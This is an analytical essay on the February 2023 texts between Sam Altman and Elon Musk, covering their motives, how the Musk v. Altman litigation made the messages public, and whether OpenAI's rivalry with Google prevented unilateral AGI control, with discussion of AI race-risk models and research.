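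Altman's insults suggest that he meant the praise. If he had called Musk a "hero" only to keep him quiet, he probably wouldn't have called him a jerk in front of two large audiences a few weeks later. The mix of admiration and irritation sounds more like his real opinion. That September, when xAI had become a direct competitor, he was still describing Musk as a jerk who had been a "talent magnet" for OpenAI in its early days, according to Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk is a ‘jerk’ but was a ‘talent magnet’ for OpenAI*.

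Repetition is not proof, because people reuse stories that work. Altman also asked Fridman for suggestions on how OpenAI could do better, and remarked, "I ask this of a lot of people". So his question to Musk on 18 February was a habitual one. He may still have wanted an answer, but the question is not evidence of a special opening to Musk.

Altman called Musk a hero again at another time when flattery could do little for him. In a memo to staff after Musk first sued OpenAI in 2024, he wrote that Musk was a hero of his and that he missed the person he had known, who competed by building better technology. Metz (2024), in *OpenAI ‘categorically disagrees’ with Elon Musk’s lawsuit against it*, reported the memo on 1 March, a day after the suit. One reason for caution is that Altman could expect a memo about Musk to leak, as its quick appearance in the press suggests. The compliment was also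 partly a criticism, since Altman was praising a Musk he said he no longer recognised.

Later that month, Altman returned to Fridman's podcast and again brought up rockets. He said, as Business Insider reported, that people had been laughing at Musk's plans for space not long ago, so he had thought Musk would have "more empathy" for OpenAI's ambitions. Altman had been making the same comparison for thirteen months, in private and in public, before and after the lawsuit.

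On 12 May 2026, Altman told the jury under oath that he had once thought incredibly highly of Musk, and that it had been "an extremely painful thing" to have someone he respected so much keep attacking OpenAI in public. As a defendant, he was not a disinterested witness. But he had written much the same to Musk a year before there was any lawsuit, so it is unlikely that he or his lawyers invented the hurt for the trial.

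In February 2023, Altman told Musk that he was "tremendously thankful for everything you've done to help". The gratitude seems to have been real, since Bloomberg Government reported that he still called himself "grateful" in court. But he also testified to complaints that he had left out of the text. "I felt like he had abandoned us," he said, and he accused Musk of failing to keep his promises and of putting OpenAI's mission in danger.

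The two readings of Altman are therefore compatible. He chose when to write and which feelings to mention, as most people do when they want somebody to stop hurting them, but what he said was probably true. The evidence is strongest for the hurt, because he described it privately in 2023 and again in court three years later. "You're my hero" is the most polished line in the message. He did admire Musk, but a fuller version would have included the word "jerk", which he used for Musk on two podcasts the following month.

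### Did Musk mean it?

Musk had been talking about the survival of humanity for longer than he had been talking about AI. In the 2012 interview that Altman remembered, he told Pelley that he had started SpaceX because humanity ought to live on more than one planet, not stay on Earth "until some eventual extinction event". In October 2014 he told an audience at MIT that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat, and he helped found OpenAI partly out of that fear. When ChatGPT came out, he wrote that "we are not far from dangerously strong AI". So "the fate of civilization is at stake" was close to how Musk ordinarily talked, though from someone else it might sound like a line prepared to win an argument.

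Musk feared AI before he had any commercial reason to use that fear against OpenAI, and when he called for AI regulation in 2020, he included Tesla.

By February 2023, however, Musk had a commercial reason. On 25 February Altman called Zilis and told her she had to leave OpenAI's board. That day she wrote to a friend that she had to resign because "E's effort has become well known" (exhibit DX 1017). The effort had very probably begun before the 18th, since it was well known by the 25th. Musk registered xAI in March, and OpenAI also dates the start of his rival company to that month.

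So Musk was very likely preparing a laboratory to rival OpenAI when he told Altman that civilization was at stake, and he did not mention it. It is less clear what Altman knew. His messages of 18 February read as if he thought he could still win over an estranged founder. A week later he knew enough to want Zilis off the board.

Musk's fear may still have been sincere. He had reasoned the same way in 2015, when he was afraid of what Google might do with AI and helped start a laboratory in response. If he now believed that OpenAI and Microsoft had become the new Google, founding xAI was the obvious next step. But the same argument suits anyone who wants to run an AI company, so founding xAI and saying it was for humanity doesn't show whether he acted out of fear or ambition.

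Musk's willingness to give something up would be better evidence of his sincerity, but his record from that spring offers little of it. In late March he signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He had registered xAI a few weeks before, and it had no such system. A pause would have hardly affected xAI while delaying the company he was trying to catch. He may have wanted one anyway, since he had long asked governments to slow the field down, but the letter doesn't distinguish that motive from the competitive one.

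Musk was also proud, and evidently wanted credit for OpenAI even as he was disowning what it had become. Altman told the jury that the attacks came from "jealousy, as we got more and more successful", and Prakash's article cited a report that Musk was "furious" about ChatGPT's success. Both descriptions come from people who had no direct knowledge of what Musk was thinking, and Altman had every reason to prefer this explanation. The missing photograph is better evidence, because Altman mentioned it to Zilis in passing, long before he had a case to win. Worry about civilization alone would not explain why Musk wrote to ask why he was not in the picture.

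Musk probably meant what he wrote about the stakes, but his apology is harder to believe. He may have regretted hurting Altman at the time, but 25 days later he was mocking OpenAI's legal structure on Twitter again, though he had not promised to stop. If he did believe that civilization depended on what OpenAI did next, it is odd that he seems not to have answered when Altman, who ran the company, asked him what it should change.

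### From hero to bully

Altman took longer than Musk to turn nasty. In March 2023, when asked about Musk's attacks, he told Fridman, "maybe I should hit back and maybe someday I will", but said that this was not his normal style. By December 2024 he was calling Musk a "bully" who liked to pick fights with other billionaires (Lake, 2024, *Sam Altman calls Elon Musk a ‘bully’ who enjoys getting into fights*). OpenAI had just argued in a long post that Musk had wanted it to be a for-profit all along.

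In February 2025 Musk led a group of investors that offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI. Altman suggested that Musk was trying to slow down a competitor. He said he did not think Musk was a happy person and that Musk probably lived his whole life "from a position of insecurity", then added, "I feel for the guy." Musk called Altman a liar and a swindler.

Two days before jury selection in April 2026, Musk messaged Brockman to ask if he was interested in settling. Brockman suggested that both sides drop their claims. Musk answered that by the end of the week Brockman and Altman would be "the most hated men in America", and added, "If you insist, so be it." Mahoning Matters' *Elon Musk threatens to make Sam Altman to most hated man* took the exchange from a filing by OpenAI's lawyers, who argued that it revealed Musk's motive for suing. Musk may have been trying to frighten the other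 side into a better offer. Even so, he was threatening to hurt them deliberately, three years after apologising to Altman and writing that it was "certainly not my intention to be hurtful".

Musk kept attacking Altman after losing the case in May. On 10 July Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees, alleging that they had stolen trade secrets to build OpenAI's hardware business, which OpenAI denied. "Scam Altman strikes again," Musk wrote, and added over the next day that Altman "might literally love scamming more than any human alive". Altman replied that Musk was the one selling stock-market investors on near-term data centres in space. The two men's companies had released competing AI models a day apart that week, and both men were courting investors, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk and Sam Altman are accusing each other of scamming investors*.

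Musk ended the exchange by writing that SpaceX would start flying the data centres next year and that Altman could come and see them "if your parole officer approves". In 2012, Musk had wanted people who doubted his rockets to visit the factory and be persuaded. Altman, now a doubter himself, had once used that story to ask for Musk's sympathy.

In October 2026 Altman told Vanity Fair that AI companies had a "window" to work together on safety. *Sam Altman Says Elon Musk Is a 'Bully'* (Welch, 2026) quotes him as saying of Musk that one sometimes has to "punch a bully back in the nose", but that he would "of course" still work with him. Altman saw no contradiction, because in his view Musk respects only people who hit back, a claim IBTimes UK also used in its headline (*Sam Altman Says Elon Musk Is a 'Bully' Who Only Respects People*, 2026). Anyone who wanted the two men to cooperate should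 therefore be glad that Altman sometimes hit back. He had tried a gentler approach in February 2023, and it did not stop the conflict for even a month.

A Chinese account of the interview, 凤凰网's *奥特曼：马斯克是霸凌者 得敢于还击他* (2026), adds that Altman would not call himself a saint but did not think he was the bigger problem of the two. It also mentions that some cooperation had already begun. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia had signed an agreement promoted by the White House, in which their companies accepted certain safety measures.

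## How did private messages end up in public records?

The February 2023 texts became public through ordinary legal procedure, not a leak or a hack. When Musk sued, each side gained the right to demand the other's messages, and a lawyer for one side later submitted these texts to the judge. After that, anyone who wanted to keep them private needed a very good reason.

### Discovery

During discovery, a stage of an American lawsuit, each side must hand over documents relevant to the dispute when the other side asks for them. The federal rules treat a text message like any other document. People can withhold confidential conversations with their lawyers, but they cannot withhold a message to a former business partner just because it is personal.

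During discovery, the parties send files to each other and not to the court, so the public doesn't see them. The judge usually also issues a protective order, which lets each side mark documents as confidential and forbids the other side from using them outside the case. Most documents exchanged in discovery never become public.

A document starts to become public when a lawyer attaches it to a motion, a formal request to the judge. The lawyer signs a declaration that the attached copies are genuine and numbers them as exhibits. Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, an anonymous dossier on the case, traces one such document, OpenAI's 2016 application for tax exemption. Microsoft handed over a copy in discovery, with a stamped serial number beginning with MSFT. A lawyer then attached it to a declaration, and it entered the court's files as document 379-95, the 95th attachment to a single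 filing.

At first the public may get only a censored version of a court filing. On 17 October 2025, OpenAI filed its motion for summary judgment, which asked the judge to decide the case without a trial. The public copy has many redactions. Several blacked-out lines follow the words "Musk repeatedly testified at deposition that", which refer to his sworn questioning before trial. More text is missing after "Musk proposed", just before a sentence about the $1 billion that OpenAI announced at its launch. Those missing words were probably no secret, since in March 2024 OpenAI had published Musk's email proposing the $1 billion. Lawyers tend to black out whatever anyone has marked confidential and let the judge decide what should be public.

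### The rules on sealing

The case was in the federal court for the Northern District of California, where Civil Local Rule 79-5 governs filings under seal. A party that wants to seal a document must explain what legitimate interest secrecy would protect, what injury publication would cause, and why a milder measure, such as blacking out a few lines, would not be enough. Citing the protective order does not count as a reason.

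Lawyers often want to file documents that the other side has marked confidential. The other side must then justify the secrecy within seven days. If it doesn't, the court may release the documents without further warning.

Sealing a document requires a stronger reason for some motions than for others. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set the test in 2006 in *Kamakana v. City and County of Honolulu*, in which a newspaper sought to unseal files from a police detective's whistleblower retaliation suit against the city. The court sided with the newspaper. It required "compelling reasons" to seal documents attached to a motion that could decide the case, but only "good cause" for those attached to lesser motions, such as disputes over discovery.

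The same appeals court widened the stricter test in 2016. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Sealing and Other Pending Motions* (2026), from a copyright lawsuit against the AI company Anthropic, applies it to any filing "more than tangentially related to the merits". The order traces the test to the public's right to know "to whom the public courts provide relief (or not)".

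Evidence attached to a summary judgment motion is very hard to keep secret. If the judge grants the motion, the case ends without a trial, and the exhibits are the only evidence anyone will have weighed. A trial would have taken place in open court, and the public should not lose access to the evidence just because the judge found a trial unnecessary.

Trade secrets can meet the *Kamakana* test, as can material that would serve only to spread libel or satisfy someone's spite. Neither embarrassment nor the risk that publication will lead to more lawsuits is enough on its own.

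Under this standard, the texts had almost no chance of staying sealed. They contained no trade secrets. Altman's assurance about hiring from Tesla came closest to business information, but he gave no names or numbers. The rest was personal and at worst embarrassing.

### When the texts came out

The court most likely unsealed the records on Tuesday 6 January 2026. Business Insider's *Diary entries, text messages, and late-night emails* reported that the court had unsealed more than 100 documents "on Tuesday" and that a judge had found enough evidence for a jury to consider. Judge Gonzalez Rogers said this at a hearing on Wednesday 7 January, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won’t Shake Musk’s Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026), so the Business Insider article must have appeared after that. Particle.news' account of the same hearing, *Judge Clears Musk’s OpenAI Lawsuit for March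 Jury Trial*, also mentioned "newly unsealed" emails and texts.

The journalist Alex Heath went through the release and published *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* on Friday 16 January 2026. He described thousands of pages that had come out "last week", which fits a release on the 6th. He did not say that they all came out on the same day, so the texts may have followed a day or two after the first batch.

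It is less clear who filed the texts. Heath and the others who reprinted them attributed them to the lawsuit without naming the party, the motion or the exhibit number. The timing suggests they accompanied the papers on summary judgment, which OpenAI had requested in October.

The texts were clearly useful to Musk's lawyers, because Altman had written that OpenAI would not have happened without Musk, and Musk's unjust enrichment claim depended on the value of his contributions. But this is weak evidence that Musk's side filed them, since lawyers also file documents that help their opponents. For example, Altman assured Musk in a 2017 email that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Musk based his fraud claim partly on that email. According to Ithildin, the judge cited the email from a declaration by David Wiener, one of OpenAI's lawyers.

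Heath opened his newsletter with Altman's line about how much the attacks hurt. The Verge, a technology news site, printed all three messages in its version of the column, *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*. The law blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World followed with the first two on 19 January. Internal Tech Emails, a newsletter with more than 50,000 subscribers, published the whole exchange on 1 February and linked to it on Twitter and Threads. Many people therefore probably first saw the texts in February, nearly four weeks after they became public.

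### Errors in the copies

Like the law blog, Heath mistakenly called the exchange an email. It was almost certainly a series of texts, as Internal Tech Emails labelled it. In the same issue, that newsletter reproduced an email by a Microsoft executive with the sender, date and recipients at the top, but the messages between Altman and Musk have no such header. Calling the exchange an email makes it sound more formal than it was. People usually have time to revise an email, while Altman's messages read as if he typed them quickly on a phone.

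Comparing the copies also helps separate Altman's typing errors from other people's. Heath, the law blog and Internal Tech Emails all have the garbled phrase "we have some screwed some stuff up", so Altman probably wrote it himself. Heath and Internal Tech Emails also both have "less important to me that getting to the right substance", where he must have meant "than". Only the law blog has "bue" for "but" and "parth" for "path", so its writer evidently retyped the message. The source was probably the court's copy, because the blog includes a closing bracket that Heath's version lacks.

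Chat GPT Is Eating the World also quoted Altman in its headline as describing himself as "hurt." He had written that "it really fucking hurts" when Musk attacks OpenAI. The change is harmless, but readers who saw only the headline would think his wording was milder.

By the time the trial began in April, the quoted wording was tidier. Roytburg correctly called the messages texts, but added capital letters to Altman's message and replaced his swear word with "[expletive]". She also wrote that Musk's reply was "now in evidence", which was premature because her article appeared on 27 April, before the jury had heard any evidence. A document filed with a motion becomes trial evidence only when the judge admits it.

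### What else the files disclosed

The texts were a small part of the January release, much of which concerned OpenAI's finances and Altman's dismissal in November 2023. Heath also picked out other items from the release.

| Document | What it disclosed |
|---|---|
| Texts between Altman, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and OpenAI's chief operating officer, November 2023 | Paying OpenAI's employees for their shares would have cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Ilya Sutskever's included, which put his stake at about $4 billion. |
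| Texts between Sutskever and Mira Murati, a senior OpenAI executive, 2022 | Sutskever worried that OpenAI treated open source as a "side show" and was not doing enough with it to "really hurt" Stability AI, an open-source rival. |
| Messages among OpenAI's leaders, October 2022 | Altman thought OpenAI was now strong enough to ask new investors for a "soft promise" not to back its competitors. |
| A filing by Musk's lawyers on Microsoft's contracts | Microsoft could earn up to 20 times its first $1 billion. Under the 2023 deal, the nonprofit would get 2 per cent of profits until outside investors had received $261 billion. |
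| Deposition of Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI director | She confirmed six incidents behind the board's decision to dismiss Altman, among them his failure to tell the board before OpenAI released ChatGPT. |
| Draft chapter of a book by Nadella | Altman demonstrated GPT-4 at a dinner at Bill Gates's house in August 2022. |

OpenAI agreed to the 2 per cent share only weeks before Musk called it a "maximum-profit company", so if his lawyers described the contract correctly, the charge was fairer than the profit cap alone would suggest. The texts about Stability AI show that Sutskever wanted OpenAI to do more with open source, but his stated reason was to damage a competitor, which is very different from the public-spirited openness that Musk said he had paid for.

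The release also caused OpenAI trouble in another court. Law360 reported on 5 February that authors and newspapers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement in New York were demanding Greg Brockman's private journal, excerpts of which had become public in Musk's case. OpenAI called the demand a "severe invasion of privacy". The *Kamakana* court had said that the risk of trouble in other litigation would not by itself justify sealing.

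### Later releases, in March and at trial

More private messages came out shortly before the trial. In the same court's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), issued on 25 March, Judge Gonzalez Rogers largely denied two more sealing requests, letting Musk black out only one sentence. She did grant Microsoft's request to seal parts of an expert witness's deposition that concerned a past family lawsuit involving him, which she ruled had no bearing on his qualifications or opinions.

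Six days later, Fortune (2026) reported on newly unredacted filings that contained texts from Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, to Musk. On 3 February 2025, Zuckerberg offered help with the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting project that Musk then led. He wrote that his teams were ready to take down content that threatened Musk's staff or exposed their personal details. Messages from the same day became a trial exhibit on 30 April. In one, Musk asked whether Zuckerberg would join him in bidding for OpenAI's intellectual property.

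At trial, the judge allowed much less delay. *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026), dated 16 March, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, required lawyers to publish admitted exhibits by 3 p.m. each day. Hearings ended at 1:40 p.m., so they had an hour and twenty minutes. They sometimes missed the deadline, and on 4 May some exhibits went up more than three hours late.

The first batch of exhibits appeared on 29 April, and The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* was a running list of emails, photographs and corporate documents. Court rules prohibited pictures and recordings, and the judge had barred smart glasses from the courtroom, so the exhibits were among the few first-hand sources for anyone who was not there.

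Trial exhibits are easier to trace than the papers released in January because each has a number and a prefix showing which side it came from, PX for Musk's lawyers and DX for the defendants'. For example, the defence introduced Musk's 17 February post as DX 1145, and the judge admitted it on 6 May. Nobody who reprinted the February 2023 texts that winter gave an exhibit number for them.

### Musk's texts in the Twitter case

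Musk's texts had already become public through an earlier court case. In 2022 he agreed to buy Twitter for $44 billion and then tried to back out, so the company sued him in Delaware to make him complete the purchase. The Associated Press article *Musk's frenemy vibe with Twitter CEO revealed in court* (2022) described the messages that came out that September, less than three weeks before the trial was due to start.

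Musk's own lawyers had filed the messages. Twitter had argued that the documents contained sensitive information and should stay secret, but his lawyers challenged this. Several other filings in the dispute were almost entirely redacted when released, but the texts were readable. A Twitter account that closely followed the Delaware court was the first to publicise them.

The Delaware release included messages between Musk and many people, such as Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey, podcaster Joe Rogan, Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison and Musk's brother. Readers could see how he wrote to friends, investors and executives about the same deal. They have only a few short exchanges with Altman, spread over several years, so it is much harder to tell which were typical.

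One of the Delaware conversations resembles the February 2023 texts. In April 2022 Musk publicly asked whether Twitter was dying. Parag Agrawal, Twitter's chief executive, texted him that comments like this were unhelpful and a distraction inside the company. Less than a minute later Musk answered, "What did you get done this week?" He added that he would not join the board and would offer to buy the whole company.

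Ten months later Altman, also a chief executive, complained to Musk about attacks on OpenAI, and Musk apologized. Musk's responses may have differed partly because Altman appealed to his feelings, while Agrawal had told him that he was causing a problem at work. Musk also owned a large part of Twitter when Agrawal wrote to him and could threaten to buy the rest, but he had no stake in OpenAI. Neither private appeal ended Musk's public criticism.

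The Delaware texts came out less than five months before Altman wrote to Musk, so anyone who texted Musk in February 2023 had reason to know that a court might one day publish the conversation. Altman's messages show little sign that he had this in mind. He swore, and he admitted to a co-founder with a grievance that OpenAI had got things wrong. Someone writing for a future judge would probably have done neither.

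### What the lawyers left out

Lawyers file the messages that help them win, and a genuine message can still mislead if the ones around it are missing. OpenAI made this complaint on 16 January, the day Heath's column appeared, writing in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) that Musk "cherry-picks" snippets from Brockman's journal. Its example was a court filing in which Musk's lawyers said he had wanted OpenAI to remain "essentially philanthropic". OpenAI printed a longer excerpt of what Musk had said in 2017, which it had also selected, and which included remarks about turning the nonprofit into a company.

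The February 2023 texts have gaps. For example, Musk's complaint about hiring from Tesla is missing. Discovery can recover emails and texts, but a phone call leaves at most a record that it took place. Witnesses can describe what they said on a call, but in this case they did so years later and with a great deal at stake.

Some messages also disappear before anyone can ask for them. On 2 February 2026, the day after Internal Tech Emails published the texts, OpenAI accused xAI of destroying evidence in a separate lawsuit between the two companies. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accuses Musk's xAI of Destroying Evidence in Court Fight* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that xAI told employees to use messaging tools that automatically delete conversations after a set time. The claim is an opponent's allegation rather than a court finding. If executives switch to such tools, future lawsuits will produce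 fewer exchanges like the one between Altman and Musk.

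## Had OpenAI kept any one company from controlling AGI, as Altman claimed?

Altman made one testable claim in his first text to Musk. He said he thought OpenAI had ensured that neither Google nor anyone else was on a path to unilateral control over AGI. As far as anyone could tell, no company was on such a path in February 2023, and OpenAI deserved some of the credit. But "ensured" was too strong, because rivals can fall behind, and one developer might plausibly pull away as AI takes over more of the research.

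### Where the aim came from

On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. Musk replied two hours later that this was "Probably worth a conversation". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects this exchange and most of the founders' other published emails.

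A month later Altman described AI for individual empowerment as "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". In the same email, though, he proposed that five people from the technology industry govern the project: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar and Facebook's co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. They would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when the answer was not obvious. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

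Both men were thinking mainly of Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014. Musk told the jury that Google had all the money, computers and talent, and that "There was no counterbalance" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Altman testified that he almost did not start OpenAI because Google seemed so far ahead (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Musk wanted to call the laboratory "Freemind" to contrast it with DeepMind, whose outlook he summed up as "one ring to rule them all" (Big Technology, *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*). In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". Altman was right that Musk had shared the aim, since Musk wrote that April that AI's power should be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person", and that this was why they had created OpenAI.

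By 2018 Musk thought OpenAI was failing to keep any one company from controlling AGI. On 31 January Andrej Karpathy, by then at Tesla, sent him a count of papers submitted to a leading AI conference. Google had 83, and the top universities had 20 to 30 each. Within the hour Musk told OpenAI's leaders that without drastic action "everyone except for Google will be consigned to irrelevance". The next day he wrote that even Tesla's chance of becoming a counterweight to Google was small, but not zero. In December, ten months after he left the board, he gave OpenAI no chance without a dramatic change and added, "Unfortunately, humanity's future is in the hands of Demis." He meant Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind. OpenAI blacked out the name when it published the email, but The Tech Emails Files prints it.

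### The founders' fear of Musk

Musk's co-founders came to worry that he would control AGI. In August 2017 Shivon Zilis, who was then carrying messages between Musk and OpenAI, told him that if they formed a for-profit company, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever could accept him having nearly full control for two or three years if he spent enough time on it. But they wanted an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI afterwards. Musk replied seven minutes later that this was "very annoying".

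He did offer to share power eventually. In September he described a board of perhaps sixteen people, "if this board really ends up deciding the fate of the world", on which he would have a quarter of the influence, a share he called his minimum comfort level.

On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts", which OpenAI later published. They admitted that they had been careless about what control would mean for the world, because thinking seriously about success had seemed "so hubristic". They told Musk that they shared his fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and that it was therefore "a bad idea to create a structure where you could become a dictator". They acknowledged that he said he did not want to control the final AGI, but they did not want to depend on his intentions. He had also insisted on being chief executive so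 that everyone would know he was in charge, although he said he hated the job.

In the email, Sutskever and Brockman also questioned Altman's motives. They wrote that they did not understand why he wanted the CEO title so much, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his "political goals".

They also rejected Musk's argument that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They replied that once the company was on track to AGI, it would matter more than any individual. Musk's argument held up better in November 2023, when nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave after the board fired Altman, and he returned. But the threat protected a chief executive from his board, which is not the kind of check the founders had been discussing.

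Altman told the jury in May 2026 that Musk had first suggested taking 90 per cent of the shares, and later asked for less but always for a majority (CTV News). Altman said that when the others asked what would happen to Musk's control when he died, Musk replied that he had not thought about it much and that maybe it should pass to his children. Altman called this a "particularly hair-raising moment". According to Bloomberg Government, Altman also testified that Musk said he wanted control only at the start but would not sign a contract limiting it. Altman did not believe Musk would give up control, because in his experience the leaders of successful start-ups rarely did.

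Musk said his majority would soon have shrunk. He told the jury that the others had gone back on an agreement because they wanted as many shares as possible for themselves.

Altman was a defendant recalling a conversation from nearly nine years before, but documents from 2017 support him on the main point. Besides the "Honest Thoughts" email, there is Brockman's journal, in which he wondered whether they wanted to be "the people who bring elon to control of the AGI", as Big Technology reported. Sutskever testified that Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me" (Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Sutskever had tried to remove Altman in 2023, but he was not neutral either, since he put his own stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, as Wang reported. The founders probably acted most clearly against unilateral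 control when they refused Musk's terms. Altman understandably didn't mention that refusal in his text, which began by calling Musk his hero.

The same worry applies to Altman. On a podcast, he said OpenAI's board had the legal ability to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this a governance failure (California Insider). If a company built AGI and its board could not remove its chief executive, competition from other companies would be the main remaining check on him.

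### Does the argument hold?

Altman did not explain his reasoning in the text, but it depends on three premises: that one developer was pulling ahead, that a strong rival would stop it from gaining sole control, and that the world is safer with several developers than with one.

Google was ahead. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, one of its research groups, had about 100,000 GPUs, the chips used to train AI. OpenAI had 600. Yet Google's lead was easier to close than either Altman or Musk expected. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than four years after Musk gave it no chance, and built it on the transformer, a design that Google researchers had published in 2017. Karpathy had warned Musk that OpenAI's open research might help Google "for free", but in this case Google's open research helped OpenAI. Publishing its best ideas made it harder for Google to monopolise the technology,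 but somebody still had to use those ideas to build a competitor, and Altman has a good claim to credit for that.

Whether a competitor can stop one company from controlling AGI depends largely on how fast AI improves once it can do AI research. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly develops better AI. At some point in that scenario, the first project to build AGI "determines what happens next for the world", and others would regain power only if that project chose to give it back. How likely the first project is to gain this much power depends on the speed, scale and concentration of the explosion.

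A three-month lead could be decisive under the timing assumed in one economic model of the AI race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It assumes that this period lasts 18 months at full speed and that progress keeps accelerating, so a laboratory is only halfway after about 15 months. A rival on the same path but three months behind would therefore be at the halfway point when the leader finished. Gan does not use the numbers to make this point.

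The founders argued for having several developers because they would restrain one another. In March 2016 Brockman drafted a reply, which Musk approved, to a fact checker from Wired. Brockman wrote that if many AI agents were roughly equal in ability, together they could restrain "any one bad actor". He added that he would not claim to have all the answers.

They already knew of an objection. That January someone had written to warn Musk that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger, and had pointed him to an essay on the subject. Sutskever summarised the essay's reasoning for the others. If a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, and AI improves very suddenly, sharing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe one. Brockman's argument depends on the agents staying roughly equal, and a sudden jump would end that equality.

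Researchers still disagree about how many AGI developers there should be. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* calls it very unclear whether merging the Western projects would be good or bad, but tentatively guesses that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. This weakly supports Altman's premise. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) instead proposes gradually folding private projects into a partnership led by the United States and its allies. It concedes that going "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one" would concentrate power further, and weighs this against possible gains in safety, security and legitimacy. Both sides consider concentration harmful but disagree about whether it is worse than a race.

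### Does a rival make the race more dangerous?

In its charter, OpenAI expressed concern about AGI development becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes this line to support its warning about a race to the bottom. OpenAI also committed in the charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to start helping it. That would leave fewer separate developers, so OpenAI had committed both to competing and, in some circumstances, to stopping.

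Gan's model quantifies the danger. Each laboratory divides its computing power between serving customers, safety research and making its models more capable. Arriving earlier improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all of them have. Each laboratory therefore gets all the benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the added risk.

The probability of catastrophe is P = 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total danger over the whole period. Delay helps because safety knowledge builds up, and a year's worth of that knowledge cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 per cent. Three racing laboratories finish in 18 months with H at about 1.39, which makes P 75 per cent. If they all followed a common limit on research, they would take 69 months and P would fall to about 4 per cent. At racing speed, a laboratory turns down an extra month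 of delay that would lower H by 0.083, although without the contest for the prize it would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.0075. Adding laboratories makes each one race harder, provided that the total danger at a given research effort does not depend on their number.

These results depend on assumed inputs, so they cannot establish that the real race is this dangerous. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of competition so that the laboratories would race at the assumed speed. With a full-speed risk of 25 per cent instead of 75, the contest accounts for 44 per cent of the difference between racing and coordination, down from 65. The comparison also leaves out losses to people outside the laboratories, so it does not count the harm a sole winner might do with its power, which was what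 Altman said OpenAI had prevented.

Musk complained that OpenAI had become closed. According to Gan, if every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would set if they coordinated. But in practice, laboratories release findings late and leave things out, and what they release also reaches foreign rivals.

Experimental evidence for the objection is thinner. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race game in pairs. In each round, a player could develop safely and advance one step, or develop unsafely and advance one and a half steps for a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Players often chose the unsafe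 option, even when the maximum was 90 per cent. They were more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind.

The researchers found these patterns only after their planned tests, on risk levels and on players' attitudes to risk, had found nothing. The effect of being behind was also statistically significant in only one of their two fullest analyses. A bigger limitation is that every player had an opponent, so the experiment cannot show whether a developer with no rival would have been more careful. It does suggest that a reckless competitor makes others reckless, which matters if OpenAI's example encouraged other companies to hurry.

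The mere belief that there will be one winner can have a similar effect. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes the resulting strategy of working on safety while racing and compromising only as much as winning requires. Developers cannot easily judge how much compromise is required because they do not know how far their rivals have got. Governments may reason the same way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind another country.

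Altman had answered this objection in May 2015, when he wrote that AI was almost certainly coming anyway. He was probably right. Google was already working on it, and by 2017 China had announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. But this shows only that somebody would have built advanced AI, while the objection is about how fast and how carefully. Competition seems to have affected the speed. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) opens with the judgement that the generative AI boom might not have come so quickly without those two companies' rivalry. Any newcomer can also use Altman's argument, as Musk could to justify xAI, and each company that does so adds to the race it describes as inevitable.

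Competition, however, does not always reduce safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can all change the outcome. One expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, suggested that developers jointly own an insurance company and use it to police one another. Altman's claim would be stronger if OpenAI had paired its challenge to Google with such an arrangement.

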